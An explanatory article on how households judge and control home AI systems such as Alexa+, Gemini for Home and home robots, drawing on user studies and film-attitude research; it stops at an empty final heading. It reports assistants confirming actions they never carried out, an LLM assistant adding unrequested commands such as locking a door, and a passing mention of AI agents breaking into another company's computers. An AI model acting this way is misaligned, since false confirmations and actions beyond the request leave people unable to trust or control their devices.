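# Judging, auditing and limiting AI systems in the home

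## What a home AI system is and what it means to control one

A home AI system is a device or service in a home that uses an AI model to interpret requests or decide what to do, together with the apps and remote servers it depends on. Examples include a smart speaker that turns a spoken sentence into a command for a lamp, a thermostat that works out its own schedule, a camera that labels what it films, and a robot that folds laundry. The definition includes the servers because much of the interpreting happens on them, and a speaker often does very little without them.

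Voice assistants brought AI systems into ordinary homes. Amazon released the Echo, the first commercial smart speaker, with its assistant Alexa in 2014. Google followed in 2016 and Apple in 2018. Most people who live with these devices have no technical training, yet they have to judge whether a device will do as they ask and what they can do when it doesn't.

### What is in homes in late 2026

Amazon and Google are replacing the software in speakers that people already own. Amazon's Alexa+ runs on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language (ChatGPT runs on one too). Amazon opened it to all US members of Prime, its paid subscription, in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* lists full access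 in the United States and Canada and early access in ten other countries. Google's counterpart, Gemini for Home, is available on every Google-made speaker, including the original model, according to Grush's *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (2026). Google plans to retire the older Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, as quoted in Schenck's *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026).

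For most households, the thing to control is still a speaker and the devices it can switch. Humanoid robots have only just gone on sale to households. The American company 1X takes orders for its robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and says that US deliveries start in 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cautions that these are company plans and not evidence of widespread use. In China, PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots to buyers in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). The company says it had built 10,000 by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, but that figure counts robots produced, not robots in use in homes. Figure, another American maker, reported that its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar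 homes, which Market Business News considers too low for everyday chores.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone in the kitchen asks a smart speaker at nine in the evening to "turn the heater off at ten". The heater is in the bedroom, connected to a smart plug, a socket adapter that software can switch on and off. Several steps take place between the request and the plug switching off, often on equipment from more than one company.

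The request has to begin with a wake word, such as "Alexa", which makes the assistant start recording and processing. The software can miss the word or react to a similar sound from the television. In a home with several speakers, the wrong one may respond. Android Planet's *De Google Assistent verdwijnt nu echt van je Google-speaker* reports that its Dutch tester in the kitchen often got an answer from the living room. Anyone present can intervene at this point by repeating the request or muting the microphone.

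Next, the speaker records speech and, in the mainstream design, uploads it to the vendor's servers, according to a review of home AI research in Zhou's *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026). Speech recognition software converts the sound into text, which can include other people's speech. The risk of this grows when an assistant keeps recording after its first answer. Amazon promotes this feature for Alexa+, which lets users say "Alexa" once and then continue the conversation, according to El Periódico's *Alexa+ llega con ambición de asistente total* (2026). A reviewer for the technology site Notebookcheck set a kitchen timer while using Alexa's Follow-Up Mode, kept talking with their parents, and later found that Alexa had deleted the timer, presumably because it had picked up part of the conversation. Users turn on Google's version, Continued Conversation,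 themselves, as Google's release notes *What's new in Google Home* (2026) indicate, so a household can leave it off.

A model then has to turn the text into an instruction that specifies the action, the device and the time. "Ten" could mean ten tonight or ten tomorrow morning. Google announced in May 2026 that it had fixed a mix-up of AM and PM in alarms, and BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* relays complaints about Alexa+ reminders with the wrong date or time. The user can prevent some of these errors by saying "ten tonight", or catch them afterwards by checking the entry in the app.

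People tend to shorten their requests as they get used to a device. *PEC-Home* (2026) studies these shortened commands and grades them by what is missing. In its example, the full request is to set the bedroom air conditioner to 26 degrees at 10 PM. The next version drops the room. The one after that also drops the temperature and the action, and asks only for "something" to happen with the air conditioner before bedtime. The model has to work out the rest. Zhou concludes from this study that past conversation alone was not enough to fill such gaps, and that the system also needed data about the household, including the current state of the home and the preferences of the people in it.

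Even a complete instruction works only if the system directs it to a device that exists. *Trail* (2026), a paper on home control with small language models, describes a test home with four devices: a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. One model responded to a request with a command for a bedroom air conditioner, which this home does not have. A request about "the light" was ambiguous because the home had two. These were small models of the kind that can run inside a home, so the example shows how the failure happens but is little evidence of how often it happens with Alexa+ or Gemini. Larger services also have trouble selecting the right devices. Google has announced better separation between homes for people with more than one, with "turn off all lights" as its example. The person who set up the devices can help by giving them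 distinct names, and if the assistant asks which heater it should switch, anyone can answer.

The command now travels to the plug, usually through one or more intermediaries, meaning the apps, hubs, voice assistants or remote servers between a person and the device that carries out the command. If the plug and the assistant come from different companies, the request may pass from the assistant's server to the plug maker's server and then back into the house. The link between the user's accounts with the two companies can expire, and the plug then appears as "offline" in the app. Google added a prompt for renewing such links in April 2026. Zhou notes that basic control fails in cloud-dependent systems when the internet connection drops. Some households avoid this with local processing, which handles requests on equipment in the home instead of on the vendor's servers. *Building the AI-powered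 local smart home* (2025), from the makers of the home automation platform Home Assistant, describes a setup that lets the owner choose a cloud model or a local one.

Because the heater is to turn off an hour later, some component must also store the instruction until ten and then carry it out. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a reviewer who had trouble with this kind of request. The old Alexa would run a bathroom fan for 15 minutes when asked. Alexa+ sometimes said it needed to create a routine (a stored sequence of actions) and then did not run it. At other times it answered "Sure", switched the fan on and never switched it off. A dozen attempts produced no consistent result. This is only one fan in one home, but the same failure would matter in any device that produces heat. A person can still walk to the bedroom and unplug the heater, which works whatever the software has done.

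Finally, the assistant replies, but its reply is weak evidence. A "Sure" at nine o'clock can't describe what happens at ten, and at best it means that some server accepted the request. Gemini has also made the opposite error of claiming to be unable to do something it supports, such as controlling lights, though Google said in May 2026 that it had reduced these cases. The plug's state in the app is better evidence than the spoken answer, and checking that the heater is cold is better still.

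### Fixed commands and language models

Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor quoted by Digitpatrox, calls the older assistants "template matchers" that look for a keyword and then expect a small number of further words. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes these assistants as trained on predefined pairs of commands and actions. For example, "turn off" plus a device name and a time leads to one action. If a phrase doesn't fit a template, the assistant apologizes. People had to learn the phrases, but one that worked once would usually work again.

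A language model accepts far looser speech. Amazon's *Alexa+ expands to Samsung TVs, BMW cars, and more in 2026* gives the example "Alexa, it feels too cold", which makes the assistant adjust the thermostat. No template connects that complaint to a temperature, so the model has to infer that it should change the setting and by how many degrees. Riedl argues that this same openness means the model can misinterpret what people say.

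It also makes the result of a sentence less predictable. A language model calculates how probable various continuations of a text are, and the software around it often picks among them partly at random, so identical input can produce different output. Engineers can reduce this randomness, but the input is seldom identical anyway, because the model may also receive the earlier conversation, the state of the devices and stored preferences. "Turn it off" after a question about music is a different request from "turn it off" after a question about heating. The model itself also changes. Google releases new features and fixes every couple of weeks and moved Gemini for Home to a new model, Gemini 3.1, in May 2026. Zhou lists unexpected changes in behaviour after a model update among the problems of cloud assistants.

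Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the task. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises a year-long home test in which Alexa+ became clearly better at home control and could lock a door, switch off lights, lower the thermostat and start a robot vacuum from a single sentence. Getting that far took the tester months of rebuilding her smart home from scratch, and Alexa+ still could not reliably make coffee with a machine designed to work with it. Opinion on Google's assistant has been mostly negative, but Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, found some reluctant switchers pleasantly surprised by its speed after a recent update. These are impressions from individual homes, and they quickly become outdated as the assistants are updated.

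Designers can regain some predictability by letting the model propose actions and having fixed rules decide whether to allow them. In the designs Zhou recommends, the model suggests an action, a separate program checks it against the list of devices and permissions, and the system records the outcome. According to Zhou, *Trail* follows this approach by letting the model choose only among rooms, devices and operations that exist in the home, and the system declines when its confidence is low. Android Planet reports that Google has taken a similar step with an update that makes Gemini ask for clarification where it used to guess. A household can't see such checks directly and can only observe whether the assistant asks or guesses.

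### Three questions and two kinds of control

"Controllable" covers at least three things that a household might want to know:

- Does it do what I expect?
- Can I stop it?
- Can I find out what it did?

A household may be able to control a device in one way but not in another. A heater on a smart plug may fail to turn off at ten o'clock as instructed but still stop when someone unplugs it. A robot vacuum may be easy to stop but leave no record of which rooms it filmed. An override is an action by a person that replaces or cancels what a device is doing or is set to do, such as stopping it. An audit here means any check, by the household or by others, of what a device did, recorded or sent, such as looking up last night's entry in the plug's history.

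A person may also be wrong about these questions. Perceived control is how far a person believes they can predict, direct and stop a device. Actual control is how far the device does as told, stops when told and stays within its limits. Each can be high or low regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

| | High actual control | Low actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived control** | Someone has watched the heater switch off at the set time on several evenings and keeps its plug within reach. | Someone hears "Sure" and goes to bed, and the bathroom fan runs all night. |
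| **Low perceived control** | A grandfather leaves the thermostat alone for fear of upsetting its program, although its dial overrides the program at once. | A guest knows that an indoor camera is recording and has neither the app nor permission to unplug it. |

The person with the fan is the least likely to notice a problem, because nothing prompts them to check. The grandfather loses only some comfort, and trying the dial once would correct his belief. The guest understands the situation correctly but can't switch off the camera, because someone else controls the permissions.

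### Who holds control

The main account holder is the member of a household whose account sets up a device and holds its permissions. That person's choices apply to everyone else in the household. Google makes the switch to Gemini at the account level, so one person using the Google Home app switches the whole household, and Grush warns that the switch can't be reversed. In his own home, most devices worked as before, but one cheap smart plug stopped working. A display from another manufacturer stayed on the old assistant and failed to understand him more often than before.

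Others in the home, such as partners, children, lodgers and guests, usually control the system by asking the speaker for things or flipping switches. They sometimes give commands by accident, as the parents chatting in the reviewer's kitchen did. Without the app, they may be unable to change a schedule or look up what a device recorded.

The vendor keeps some control as long as the product depends on its software and servers. It can improve a device or remove functions overnight. Amazon has moved some customers to Alexa+ automatically, and Fortune reported in September 2026 that Samsung customers were complaining of spoiled food after an update disabled their smart fridges. A single request may also involve several vendors. If a heater stays on after someone asks the assistant to turn it off, the fault may lie with the company that runs the assistant or the one that made the plug, and the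 household may not know which to call.

Some robots also have a remote operator, usually a vendor employee, who can see through the robot's cameras or steer it. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO's owner schedules these sessions and gives the operator access, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected.

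## How people decide whether a device is under their control

Most people can't inspect the software behind a heater or a speaker, so they judge the device by whether it worked last time, whether it shows what it is doing, whether its actions make sense, whether a switch is nearby and who made it. How they interpret these cues depends on their mental model, which is their idea, right or wrong, of how the device works. When a lamp comes on by itself, one person may conclude that it is broken and another that it is still learning.

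### The cues

Past reliability is the plainest cue to whether a device is under control. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed smart home owners through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and interviewed eight of them. Of the 43 people whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 65% reported at least one occasion when a device didn't work as intended, and 28% reported repeated trouble. One interviewee's television misunderstood spoken commands so often that they gave up on it for a long time and then replaced it. Trust can also fall when nothing has broken. Another interviewee had to relearn how to set up a routine every time, and relied on routines only in the room where the household's animals live.

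People also look for a sign that a command has arrived. An interviewee with nearly 50 devices would open the app to make sure the heating had come on "rather than just trust it". Another praised a button in the Philips Hue app that makes a bulb blink to show which lamp they are about to change. Such signs can be wrong. The "Sure" about the bathroom fan was false reassurance, while an app used by one of Zaidi and colleagues' interviewees listed a device as offline when it was running.

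Knowing why a device acted matters most after it makes a mistake. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) had 20 people in Taiwan act out life in a home that predicted what they wanted and switched on appliances accordingly. All but two tried to work out what information the system had used and why it had chosen its actions. One wanted to know which of their movements had led the system to make a mistake with high confidence, so they could try to weaken that connection.

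People are more lenient when a switch is within reach. One participant in Taiwan didn't mind a wrong action because they were already walking towards the switch and could turn the appliance off on the way. Another objected to having to cross the room to undo an error. A reachable switch is more closely tied to actual control than the other cues are, as with unplugging the heater. But it depends on where the person is, and a plug behind a wardrobe is hard to reach, especially at night.

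There is less evidence on brands. In *Control in Context*, one of the eight interviewees wanted to buy new devices only from Nest or Tapo, and four were reluctant to buy devices that would take effort to fit into their existing system. Their reasons had more to do with avoiding another app than with trust in a company. Brand loyalty that looks like trust may therefore be partly a wish to avoid extra work. Either way, it is weak evidence that a particular heater will stop when told to.

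### How a mental model turns cues into a verdict

People use their mental model of a device to explain what they observe. A device that makes mistakes can still feel controllable if they think the cause is something they can influence. They feel there is nothing they can do about the same mistake if they think the cause lies in a factory or on a server.

Chiang and colleagues found that some participants thought of the system as a finished product whose actions were simply right or wrong. These participants showed little interest in its reasoning and tended to leave errors to the manufacturer. One said that engineers should fix them because users could do nothing about them. Other participants thought of the system as a learner and came up with ways to teach it. Some wanted to adjust its settings, such as how close a person must be to an appliance before it switches on. Some would repeat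 a gesture and give the same feedback until the system learned. Some would move the air conditioner's remote away from the television's so that a camera could more easily tell which one they were reaching for. Others changed their own behavior to suit the system, including one participant who kept staring at the light and its switch in the hope of raising the system's confidence.

None of this could have worked in the laboratory, because the researchers were switching on the appliances themselves, following a script. The participants' theories show how quickly people form a detailed account of how a machine works from very little information. The researchers had told them only that a camera on the ceiling detected their behaviour, but a few supposed that it also measured body temperature or eye contact. The participants knew that they were acting out imagined situations, so their theories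 don't show what they would believe about a device at home.

People with a wrong idea of how a system works can also overlook control that they have. The owners in *Control in Context* often assumed that a hub such as Google Home could do everything that each manufacturer's own app could. One found that the Nest app showed the thermostat's history and Google Home didn't. The same person could use voice commands through the hub to view a camera but not to turn it. Someone who knows only the hub might reasonably conclude that the history doesn't exist or that the camera is fixed. In other cases the limit is real. The interviewee's wife couldn't change a routine that the interviewee had added in the Tapo app, because the app tied it to one account.

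How quickly people expect a device to learn also affects whether they feel in control of it. Eleven of the participants in Taiwan mentioned how fast a home should learn their habits, and nine of them expected it to do so within a week. One, who allowed only three days, said that a system needing a week would start to lose their trust and that they wouldn't use it. A thermostat that needs a month to learn a household's schedule would be too slow for these participants, even if it were working as designed. Another participant said they would accept errors and teach the system slowly if the seller had told them beforehand that learning could take several weeks.

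### Why people accepted some wrong actions

In the Taiwanese study, participants aged 20 to 33 each played through 12 short scenes in a laboratory furnished as a living room. A moderator described each situation, such as waking up or coming home from work, and told them which appliance they intended to turn on. The researchers then switched on the wrong appliance, or switched one on too early or too late. In some scenes, a message arrived before or after the action, by phone, voice, a cardboard smartwatch or a strip of lights. The message could include the system's confidence, such as "20% confidence" that the person wanted the air conditioner.

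Participants often accepted a wrong action if they could see how the system might have arrived at it. One excused a mistake because the two remote controls lay side by side. Another wanted the air conditioner but got the television, and decided the system had predicted their next move, since they might well watch television afterwards. They were judging whether the action was reasonable rather than whether the device had done what they wanted.

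The system's stated confidence changed these judgements, even though Chiang and colleagues had assigned the confidence levels to the scenes at random. The levels therefore gave no indication of whether an action would be right. Participants found low-confidence mistakes understandable and disliked confident mistakes most. When the system turned on the right appliance with 20% confidence, one participant still called it a wrong prediction because the figure should have been higher. Participants also interpreted the figure differently. One wondered whether 20% confidence in one thing implied 80% confidence in the opposite, and another thought it made the system sound like an unwilling secretary.

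The participants were probably lenient partly because of the setting. The moderator had told them what to want, so a wrong action went against a wish they had held for a few minutes at most. Mistakes also didn't add to their electricity bills or disturb their sleep. They became stricter when they thought about more serious consequences, and one said a system should always ask before turning on gas.

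If people let a plausible mistake stand in a home that actually learns, the system may treat their silence as approval and repeat the mistake. Chiang and colleagues warn that going along with errors in this way could make the predictions worse over time. People would then lose control of the device while still feeling that they understood it.

### Moving between the switch and the hub

Zaidi and colleagues order the ways of controlling a device by how many intermediaries stand between the person and the device. The device's own switch has none. A manufacturer's app adds one or two, and a hub or voice assistant that works across brands usually adds more. Owners seldom stay with one method.

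| Where the person gives the command | Why owners use it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or buttons on the device | It is a fallback when an app or a connection fails | Someone has to be there, and it handles one device at a time |
| Manufacturer's app | It has detailed settings, history and error messages | Each brand may need its own app, and some limit changes to one account |
| Hub or voice assistant | It handles many devices and brands in one place | It lacks some functions and adds another place where things can fail |

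People use the hub because it is convenient. In the survey, people who owned more devices made more use of central control. The interviewee with nearly 50 devices relied heavily on it, but admitted that it wasn't easy to remember what each one was called. Owners went back to the device itself when they needed something the hub couldn't do, such as updating the device's software, or when something went wrong.

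After a failure, people who normally used a hub tended to check the hub's app or the voice assistant first, to see whether the command had gone through. If that didn't explain the problem, they opened the manufacturer's app, and some then switched the device off and on again. Half of the survey participants described restarting the device as part of how they fixed problems, 36% restarted or reconnected its internet connection, and only 12% contacted technical support. The manufacturer's app often gives better information about the fault. When a Roomba robot vacuum stops halfway through cleaning, for instance, its app shows an error code, while a hub may report only that the device isn't responding.

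A breakdown sometimes damaged trust in one way of controlling a device rather than in the device itself. After a long attempt to fix the setup they wanted, one owner gave up and "resigned" themselves to the app. Another returned a Kasa switch after repeatedly having to reconnect it to Google Home. Among survey participants, 9% had returned a device after an error and 11% had given up on some type of device altogether. The person who learned to check the heating in the app had a more useful response, because they felt less sure of the automation but knew more about whether it had worked.

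These accounts come from fairly committed users. Zaidi and colleagues required at least four smart devices for the survey and invited people with the most devices to interviews first. They relied on what people remembered and heard from only one person in each home. The interviews took place between September 2023 and March 2024, before Alexa+ and Gemini for Home reached ordinary households. Working down from the hub to the switch should still help when the assistant runs on a language model, but finding the cause may be harder. An owner can repeat a fixed command to see whether the fault returns, but repetition was inconclusive with the bathroom fan.

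### Acting without asking

People can feel overruled by an assistant even when it does exactly what they would have wanted. Researchers in South Korea explored this in a 2024 experiment with six pairs of volunteers. One person in each pair spent about two and a half hours in a furnished studio flat with a voice assistant that offered help without being asked. The other secretly played the assistant from a control room, watching through cameras and typing what the speaker would say. They could also operate the television, lights, blinds and robot vacuum.

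The hidden operators made about 30 unprompted remarks per session, and none of the residents reported annoyance. Residents who turned down an offer often meant "not now", and several wanted the assistant to make the same offer another time. But they didn't want it to operate devices without permission, even when the right action seemed obvious. One resident was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to lower the volume. He said this was exactly what he wanted, but he still wouldn't want the assistant to do it without asking. Another felt the same about turning off music at the start of a film, since she might occasionally want both.

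The participants in Taiwan were more willing to let the system act, and most wanted it to go ahead without asking when its confidence was high. The results may differ because the Taiwanese scenes involved turning on something the person already intended to use, whereas the residents in the flat were considering changes to something they were already enjoying. In the Korean study, the hidden operators always asked first, so the residents could only imagine how they would feel about an assistant that didn't.

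Unrequested action bothered some participants in Taiwan. One called it "disrespectful" when the system turned on the television without asking first, and another found it assertive. A few said that silent automation would frighten them. Advice seems to cause less offence. In the Korean flat, the assistant reminded one resident to be careful with fire and told another that washing up straight after a meal keeps insects away, and both took it well. They could ignore the advice, but a device that lowers the heating to save its owner money, or refuses to raise it, takes that choice away. Neither experiment included a device that refused an instruction for someone's own good, so we can only infer from milder cases that people would resent one. The inference seems safe, because people wanted to be asked even about changes they welcomed.

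Language models make unrequested actions more likely because they fill in what a vague request leaves out. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built IoTGPT, an assistant that breaks a request into smaller tasks and turns them into device commands. When the researchers told it to save energy if nobody was home, it turned off the appliances and added a command to lock the door. When it started without any stored knowledge, its rate of excessive commands ranged from about 8% to 22%, depending on the underlying model, and more capable models tended to add more. The researchers point out that many of the extra commands were potentially useful. Some owners would want the door locked, for example, but it could shut out someone who had stepped into the garden without a key.

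IoTGPT shows the user the full list of commands for review before anything runs. In a study, 15 people aged 24 to 32 rated such lists from IoTGPT and two earlier research assistants for eight requests, including "Help me cool off". On whether the lists included all the necessary commands, IoTGPT averaged 5.95 out of 7 in the first simulated home, compared with 3.68 and 2.47 for the others. The three systems ranked in the same order in the researchers' separate accuracy tests. People can apparently tell a better plan from a worse one when they can see every command, which a spoken "Sure" doesn't let them do. The study is limited as evidence about control because participants judged the plans against preferences that the researchers had drawn from artificial usage records, not against their own. It also didn't measure whether people felt in control, though a second part measured workload and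 ease of use.

### Controls that reassure without working

Some controls raise people's confidence whether or not the controls work. In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings that were supposed to change what people saw in a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had settings to use, even if the settings didn't work. When the feed failed to match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

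The result applies to some home devices better than others. People can mistake a dead control on a feed for a working one because it is hard to tell whether the feed has changed in the way they asked. With a light switch, they would notice the failure within a second. But a slider meant to make a thermostat "learn faster" could do nothing for weeks before anyone noticed, and a person can't hear whether a mute button has cut the microphone. A feeling of control is weaker evidence that a control works when its effects are slow or hard to perceive.

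Seeing more clearly how a smart home will use information may not make it seem more controllable. In *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents*, Sieger, Hermann and colleagues showed animated films to 303 people in Germany in 2020. In one film, a resident taught his home by announcing what he was doing, such as watching television. In the next, the home switched the light on or off and he told it whether that was right. The researchers expected the first method to seem more controllable because viewers could see more clearly how the home would use the information. Instead, viewers rated the second slightly more controllable, at 3.86 out of 5 against 3.66.

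This may be because the light in the second film came back on as soon as the resident said "wrong", so viewers saw a command take effect. They also saw that film last, which could have influenced their ratings. The difference was small, and it wasn't statistically significant among people who already owned smart home technology.

The same researchers then invited people into a prototype smart home to teach it to recognise their activities. Participants felt more in control after the training. This was a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, like those in Taiwan and South Korea, in which people behind the scenes simulate some or all of the technology. The result is therefore evidence about the experience of teaching a home, but it can't show that participants gained any control over a working system.

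Even a little real control can also make people much more willing to use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts for money and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People often reject an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, but far more were willing to use this one if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Their forecasts also improved, because the algorithm was more accurate than they were.

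In a home, this suggests that people could accept a thermostat that lets them change the temperature by one degree almost as readily as one with a full range. The dial would work, but they could still misjudge how much it lets them decide, especially if the automatic schedule returns an hour later, so acceptance is a poor measure of control. Still, allowing a small adjustment needn't be a trick, because in the forecasting experiments it led people to use something that helped them.

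Misplaced confidence may also affect how people protect their homes. In *The Illusion of Control in Smart Homes*, Marghalani, Aljoby and Asadullah (2025) surveyed 102 people about their knowledge of security, their sense of control and their security habits. People who were overconfident about managing security tended to have weaker security practices. Feeling safe may lead people to stop taking precautions, but a survey can't show that the confidence came first. People who take few precautions may instead be confident because they know little about the risks. The survey also concerns protection against outsiders, rather than whether a device does what its owner set it to do, such as turning off a heater at ten.

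### The value of feeling in control

Feeling in control still matters, because people want to feel at ease at home. A device that makes them feel powerless has a real drawback even if it obeys every instruction. Feeling in control can also lead people to use controls that work. The grandfather who never touches the thermostat gets no benefit from its working dial, and the participant in Taiwan who believed that only engineers could fix errors had no reason to give feedback.

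In the survey by Marghalani and colleagues, people who understood and trusted an app's privacy statement were more likely to take protective measures, and people who found the connections between their devices too complex were less likely to. Respondents who felt too sure of themselves also did worse. Confidence seems to help when it leads people to open the settings and to do harm when it convinces them they don't need to.

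A working control can be worth having even if someone never uses it, because it will work on the day they need it. A fake control is just as comforting until that day. If a parent believes that a button stops the robot and it doesn't, their earlier comfort won't make up for finding out while the robot is moving towards a child. Designers who want people to feel in control can avoid this problem by making the control work and showing its effect, as the blinking bulb does.

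### Whose judgements the studies recorded

The participants in these studies do not represent everyone who lives with home AI systems. The Taiwanese participants were 24.5 years old on average, and the residents of the Korean flat were between 22 and 30. People as old as 81 watched the German films, but watching an animated resident for a few minutes is very different from living with a device. Volunteers for technology research probably tolerate errors better than a partner or lodger who did not choose the device.

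Most sessions also ended within a few hours, before the novelty had worn off. In the Korean study, a human operator understood residents far more reliably than current assistants do, which removed a common source of frustration. Samsung, which sells voice assistants and appliances, paid for that study, so the encouraging results on unprompted help deserve an independent check.

The largest gap is in research on the assistants now arriving in homes, such as Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. None of these studies followed a household using one for months and compared what its members believed about their control with a record of what the devices did. The owners in *Control in Context* described their own homes but had older assistants, and the people who tried IoTGPT used a language model in simulated homes.

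## How films and news reports shape the judgement

People also get ideas about AI from films and news reports. Most have seen films in which machines turn against their makers. In 2026 they could also read about real AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) breaking into another company's computers. Such stories might make someone trust their smart speaker less or check it more often. But researchers have mostly asked people about robots or AI in general, so conclusions about speakers and thermostats are inferred from those studies.

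### Film audiences and their attitudes to robots

Far more people have seen a robot in a film than in person. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If films shape what people believe about machines, they could have influenced most of these respondents.

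The simplest way to look for an influence is to ask people what they have watched and what they think of robots. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), at the University of Cambridge, did this with 287 people in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*. They recruited 132 at a London film event, where visitors explored a warehouse full of actors and sets before a screening of *Blade Runner*, and the rest online. Participants ticked which of 12 robot films they had seen and filled in a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots.

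People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so differences in film-watching accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each associated with slightly better attitudes. No film with a threatening robot, including *The Terminator*, was associated with significantly worse ones.

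In 2016, researchers at Pennsylvania State University found a similar pattern among older people. They asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with a robot in them, according to the university's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*. Those who named more films were less anxious about robots and had more favourable attitudes, which were linked to a greater intention to use one. This held even when the robots they named weren't friendly helpers, though people felt better about robots if they had sympathized with the one in the film.

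Neither survey shows that watching films made anyone more comfortable. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction may already be interested in technology, and a *Blade Runner* event is likely to attract such people. The survey of older adults has a similar problem, because recalling three robot films takes either a good memory or some interest in the subject. Every respondent named at least one film, so the survey also can't show how people who remember none feel about robots.

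In Germany, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) reported a more worrying result in *Great Expectations?*, which covered specific fears as well as general feelings. They first interviewed 13 students. Nine brought up robot films, and seven mentioned the fear that robots might rise against humans. Most of the 13 had never met a social robot, one built to interact with people.

Horstmann and Krämer then ran an online survey of 433 people with an average age of 29. Participants said which of 25 film and television robots they remembered and rated each one from negative to positive. They also said how far they agreed with statements drawn from science fiction plots, such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans."

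People who knew more negatively perceived film robots, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, expected more strongly that robots would become a threat. The relationship was modest, and knowledge of good and bad film robots, reports about real robots and contact with real robots together explained only 5% of the variation in answers. On average, participants leaned slightly towards disagreeing that robots would become a threat (2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5).

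Knowing negative robot characters from films didn't predict general anxiety about robots, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." Enthusiasm for technology was a much better predictor, and enthusiasts were less anxious.

The survey also measured how capable people felt when handling technical devices, which is close to what perceived control means for a household. Once Horstmann and Krämer had taken the other measures into account, feeling capable had no relationship with expecting a robot threat. People can believe that robots will one day rebel, or dismiss the idea, whether or not they find their household appliances easy to manage.

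This survey can't show whether films make people fear robots. People who already expect trouble from robots may watch more films about it or remember the villains better. Participants also answered the questions about film robots before the questions about their fears, so they may have been thinking of the Terminator when they described those fears.

### An experiment with a friendly robot

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the problem of viewers choosing their own films by assigning them. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the service robot that looks after him. Twenty-seven watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robot and follows journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine.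 Both films are set in the near future, and participants found them equally absorbing.

People who had watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of what a service robot for older people is. They scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't watched it, and the difference was just as large when they answered again online about two weeks later. But they weren't noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and both could easily be due to chance.

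Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Participants with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel that it suited them and their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use a robot. However, the experiment randomised only the choice of film. The later steps are correlations between people's answers, so they have the same weakness as the surveys. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of the technology may put some people off, which could explain why overall willingness hardly changed. With 56 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real change of up to about half a point.

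The clearer idea was also self-reported. Participants rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people," and nobody checked whether what they had learned from the film was true of any real robot. People could leave the cinema more confident about what a robot will do but no better at predicting it. Buyers of the first home robots may be in this position, since they will have had little chance to see one fail.

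It is unclear whether a frightening film would have the same effect. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that stories in which technology is a dangerous result of human arrogance might lead to more negative results. They also describe an earlier experiment by Rapp and colleagues, in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical than when it was set in everyday life. Audiences therefore seem to discount some, but not all, of what they see in science fiction.

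### How the film studies fit together

These results are compatible because a person can like robots, want one to carry the shopping, and still think that robots might rebel in fifty years. The Cambridge and Penn State surveys measured general feelings, as did the anxiety questions in Germany, where negative film robots made no clear difference. The link with threatening robots appeared when Horstmann and Krämer asked about rebellion, the plot of the films in question.

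Self-selection probably explains much of the rest. Science fiction fans see more robot films of every kind and tend to like technology, so they would look more relaxed about robots in a survey even if the films had no effect. The experiment removed this difference between the groups, and general willingness to use a robot then barely changed.

Films may have a larger effect on what people think machines can do. In the German survey, people with more experience of robots, most of it from films and media reports, rated the skills of real robots more highly. People who gave higher ratings expected robots to play a larger part in their own lives. Overestimating a household device can be as much of a problem as fearing it. For example, someone who expects a robot to understand "be careful with that" may leave it unsupervised with something fragile.

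Films probably matter most for devices that people haven't lived with. After a year with a smart speaker, an owner has seen hundreds of requests succeed or fail, and that experience provides more specific cues than *The Terminator* does. Few people have that much experience with a humanoid robot. Participants in Germany with more contact with real robots, mostly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, were slightly less likely to expect a threat, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

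### A speaker that sent a private conversation

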